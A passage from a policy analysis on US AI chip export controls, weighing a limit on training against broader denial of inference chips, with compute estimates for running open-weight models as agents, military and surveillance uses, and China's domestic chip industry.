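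The same experiment is also good evidence for limiting training. With a fixed budget of 10 million tokens, a model from August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and one from February 2026 completed 9.8. Eighteen months of model improvements therefore raised the average much more than a tenfold increase in inference did. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, the institute later found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step attack of this kind.

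Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ operations of training might need only 10²⁴ if the developer compensates with more inference. On a cluster at the November 2026 threshold, that would cut the training time from about 12 years to about six weeks. But Ansari did not measure this hundredfold saving, and the experiments above show only that inference can partly substitute for training.

### Inference as an input to AI research

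Companies also run models to help them build the next model. AI agents, models that use tools such as a programming environment to carry out tasks over many steps, can write research code, start experiments and watch for faults.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day, at customer prices. Fortune (2026) had reported just over $600 a day for mid-August, so usage had roughly quadrupled within three months. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

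The agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed about three-quarters of complex programming tasks on the software that serves models. These figures are strong evidence that inference has become an important input to AI research. They do not measure how much sooner the next model will arrive, because a laboratory can complete more tasks and still have to wait for a few difficult ones.

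Somala argued in 2025 that greater inference capacity would let a country run more automated researchers and explore more ideas, but noted that the researchers' experiments need training chips. Under a perfectly enforced limit on training, a Chinese laboratory might have thousands of agents proposing better ways to train a model, but only Chinese processors to test them on. OpenAI has plenty of chips for both inference and training, so its experience can't show how useful the agents would be without the experiments, and the idea that inference alone would let China catch up is still a forecast.

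### Training DeepSeek-V3 or running it

A cluster at the threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, about 758 H100s, could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. Since DeepSeek has published the model's parameters, a company could also skip the training and use the cluster to run V3 as agents from the first day.

At 74 billion operations per token, and with the chips at 10 per cent of their 16-bit peak, as is typical for generation, the cluster produces:

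758 × 989 trillion × 0.10 ÷ 74 billion ≈ 1 million tokens per second

The cluster could run about 20,000 agents at once, each writing 50 tokens per second, much faster than a person can type. Over five months they would write about 13 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the 14.8 trillion used to train V3.

The number of agents rises and falls in proportion to the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach:

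| Utilisation | Tokens per second | Agents at 50 tokens per second | Agents at 20 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 510,000 | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| 10% | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 51,000 |
| 20% | 2,000,000 | 41,000 | 101,000 |

The H100 servers that generated answers in LMSYS's test reached about 21 per cent by this measure, but the prompts were short and other servers processed them. Agents often work with long records of code and earlier steps. The formula leaves out the arithmetic for relating each new token to that record, which for V3 can exceed all the other arithmetic combined, so 2 to 5 per cent is a safer assumption for long tasks.

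Memory also limits how many agents the cluster can run at once. At about 70 kilobytes per token, an agent with a record of 50,000 tokens needs 3.5 gigabytes. The cluster has about 60,000 gigabytes, and ten copies of V3 at one byte per parameter would fill 6,700 of them. The remaining memory could hold the records of about 15,000 such agents, or half as many if each record were twice as long.

Several thousand agents is therefore a reasonable estimate under most assumptions, but it overstates the cluster's power. V3, a 2024 model, would fail at many tasks that newer agents can do. At $2 per chip-hour, the cluster rents for about $36,000 a day, which is what the model usage of 15 median OpenAI researchers would cost at list prices. OpenAI's prices include a profit and its models probably cost more to run, but a few thousand V3 agents are clearly not equivalent to a few thousand researchers.

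The company could run a newer open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. A model that used twice as many parameters per token would halve the number of agents the company could run but might make each of them far more useful. Training such a model from scratch could take years on the same cluster. A limit on frontier training would therefore barely constrain a customer with this much computing power, since it could hardly do such training anyway and would still be allowed to run existing models, which it could do well.

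### Weapons, spying and cyberattacks

A military that wants to use AI can start with an open-weight model, and these are not far behind the best models. Transformer reports that DeepSeek put its own V4 model three to six months behind the leading ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in its *Data Insights* in October 2026 that the best open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

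Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test by Epoch, GLM 5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from security patches that had not yet reached users. The test covered only one kind of attack, but it is direct evidence that a company or an army can get a dangerous capability just by running a model.

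At $2 per chip-hour, $1,000 would rent a server with eight H100s for less than three days. Neither a limit on training nor any realistic limit on chips would prevent this, so people who favour limiting only training can fairly say that their rule is no worse than the broader one in this case.

Even mass surveillance may not take many chips. Suppose an intelligence agency wants a model the size of V3 to read a billion 100-token messages a day, or about 1.2 million tokens per second. At 40 per cent of peak speed, which is realistic for reading, the agency would need about 220 H100s, less than a third of the November threshold. A smaller model could read them with fewer chips.

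Broad denial can do more to limit uses that need a lot of inference, such as analysing video from millions of cameras or running huge numbers of cyberattacks at once. The number of chips limits how much of this an operator can do, whether or not it trains a model. Outsiders do not know how much Chinese forces depend on such uses, so estimates of the military benefit of denying inference chips are mostly forecasts.

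Supporters of a limit on training also say that most inference is commercial, which is very likely true because far more people use chatbots than work in military intelligence. But even a small military share can matter. One per cent of the 1.3 million H20s that Chinese companies had on order in 2025 would be 13,000 chips, with combined computing power more than two and a half times the November threshold.

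### The American lead and American sales

A limit on training alone would help preserve the American lead if that lead means having the best models. It would not preserve a lead over China in computing power, because it would allow unlimited chip sales for inference.

The January 2026 policy was partly about the quantity of computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Unlimited sales for inference could narrow that gap considerably if Beijing allowed the imports.

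Somala feared that China could run more inference than the United States with much less hardware. In that calculation, China has one-fifteenth of the hardware but uses it 30 times as efficiently, so it can run twice as much inference. The thirtyfold figure comes roughly from comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o1, two models from the same period. It is a weak basis for a forecast about whole countries, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies can copy them.

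Inference capacity is growing faster than chips' arithmetic capacity. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li, November 2026) estimates the world's capacity to run AI agents from chip sales and an index of each chip's performance. By this estimate, agent capacity grew 4.6 times while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times, so the average unit of 8-bit arithmetic supported about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A rule based on arithmetic, such as one that uses TPP, can therefore become a less accurate measure of how much inference a customer can do.

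Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, expect the computing hardware produced over two years to be able to support tens to hundreds of millions of agents using the most capable current models, or billions using cheaper ones. The growth over the past year is an estimate based on data, but this is a projection from expected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, and delays in building data centres could slow the projected growth. Neither figure shows that there will be enough useful work for all these agents.

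As demand grows, sales to China are more likely to leave American users short of chips. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. IFP argued in 2025 that Nvidia could already sell every chip it could make, so each H20 made for China used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to an American customer. In a shortage, a limit on training alone would protect Nvidia's access to the Chinese market, but Nvidia would earn little extra if it could have sold the same capacity at home. The January 2026 policy addresses this problem by requiring exporters to put American orders first, a condition unrelated to workloads.

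### How quickly models lose their value

A perfect limit on training would gradually make China's inference less valuable. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It also finds that the price of inference at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

Even at the slowest of those rates, work that cost $81 on one date would cost $1 two years later. Some of the saving comes from better chips and software, which a company without new models could still use. But much of it comes from training smaller models to match earlier, larger ones. A country that could only run old models would pay far more than its competitors for the same work, and could not do some of the newest work at all.

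The best argument for limiting only training is that open-weight models are just months behind the frontier because companies, many of them Chinese, keep training new ones. If Z.ai and DeepSeek had to stop, the best downloadable models could fall further behind every month. A limit on training would then reduce military capabilities too, although slowly. This weakens the objection that relies on open-weight models.

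The argument assumes that Chinese companies can't get newer models elsewhere. OpenAI published the parameters of two models in August 2025, and other American companies also release open-weight models. Somala suggested that the United States should weigh the advantage it gives up with each release, since an advanced open-weight model helps China make up for its disadvantage in pre-training. Without some restraint on releases, American laboratories would keep supplying new models that China could run on its unrestricted inference chips.

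### Chinese chip making

Opponents of broad denial warn that it gives China a stronger reason to make its own chips. A Chinese cloud company that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei. Huawei then gains income and experience, and programmers adapt their software to its Ascend processors. If Nvidia could sell inference chips freely, Huawei would face a strong competitor in the part of the market where its own products do best.

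According to Somala, Huawei's 910C chip delivered 60 per cent of an H100's inference performance after DeepSeek optimised the software for it. The share of chips that came out usable had doubled in a year to 40 per cent, and Huawei planned to make 100,000 910Cs and 300,000 of the older 910B in 2025. IFP replied that much of this depended on more than two million dies that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for shell companies, and on imported memory that Huawei had stockpiled. China could not yet make either at scale.

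It is much harder to tell how much of this effort the controls caused. China set up its first national semiconductor fund in 2014, eight years before the chip controls, and its largest, worth 344 billion yuan, in May 2024, after the United States had tightened the controls. The timing is consistent with the controls having increased the effort, but China would have wanted its own chips anyway, and nobody can observe how much it would have spent without the controls.

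Selling more American chips may not hold Huawei back either. If Huawei can already sell everything it makes, as IFP's account of the shortage suggests, then Nvidia's sales add to China's supply without taking many customers from Huawei. Beijing can also reserve the market for domestic companies at any time, and did something similar in 2026 when it kept most licensed H200s out of the mainland.

Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the semiconductor supply chain. The November 2026 rule also made it harder for chip designers in restricted countries to have advanced processors made abroad, so the United States is trying to slow the development of substitutes as well as deny access to the original chips. Ansari nevertheless judges that a few companies' dominance of advanced chip making is coming to an end.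 If that forecast is right, broad denial will work only for a limited time, though Ansari gives no firm date.

A limit on training alone would still push China to develop its own advanced chips. Chinese companies could buy American chips for inference but would need domestic ones to train models. Chinese demand, and probably state money, would then concentrate on processors good enough for frontier training, which are the chips the United States most wants China not to have.
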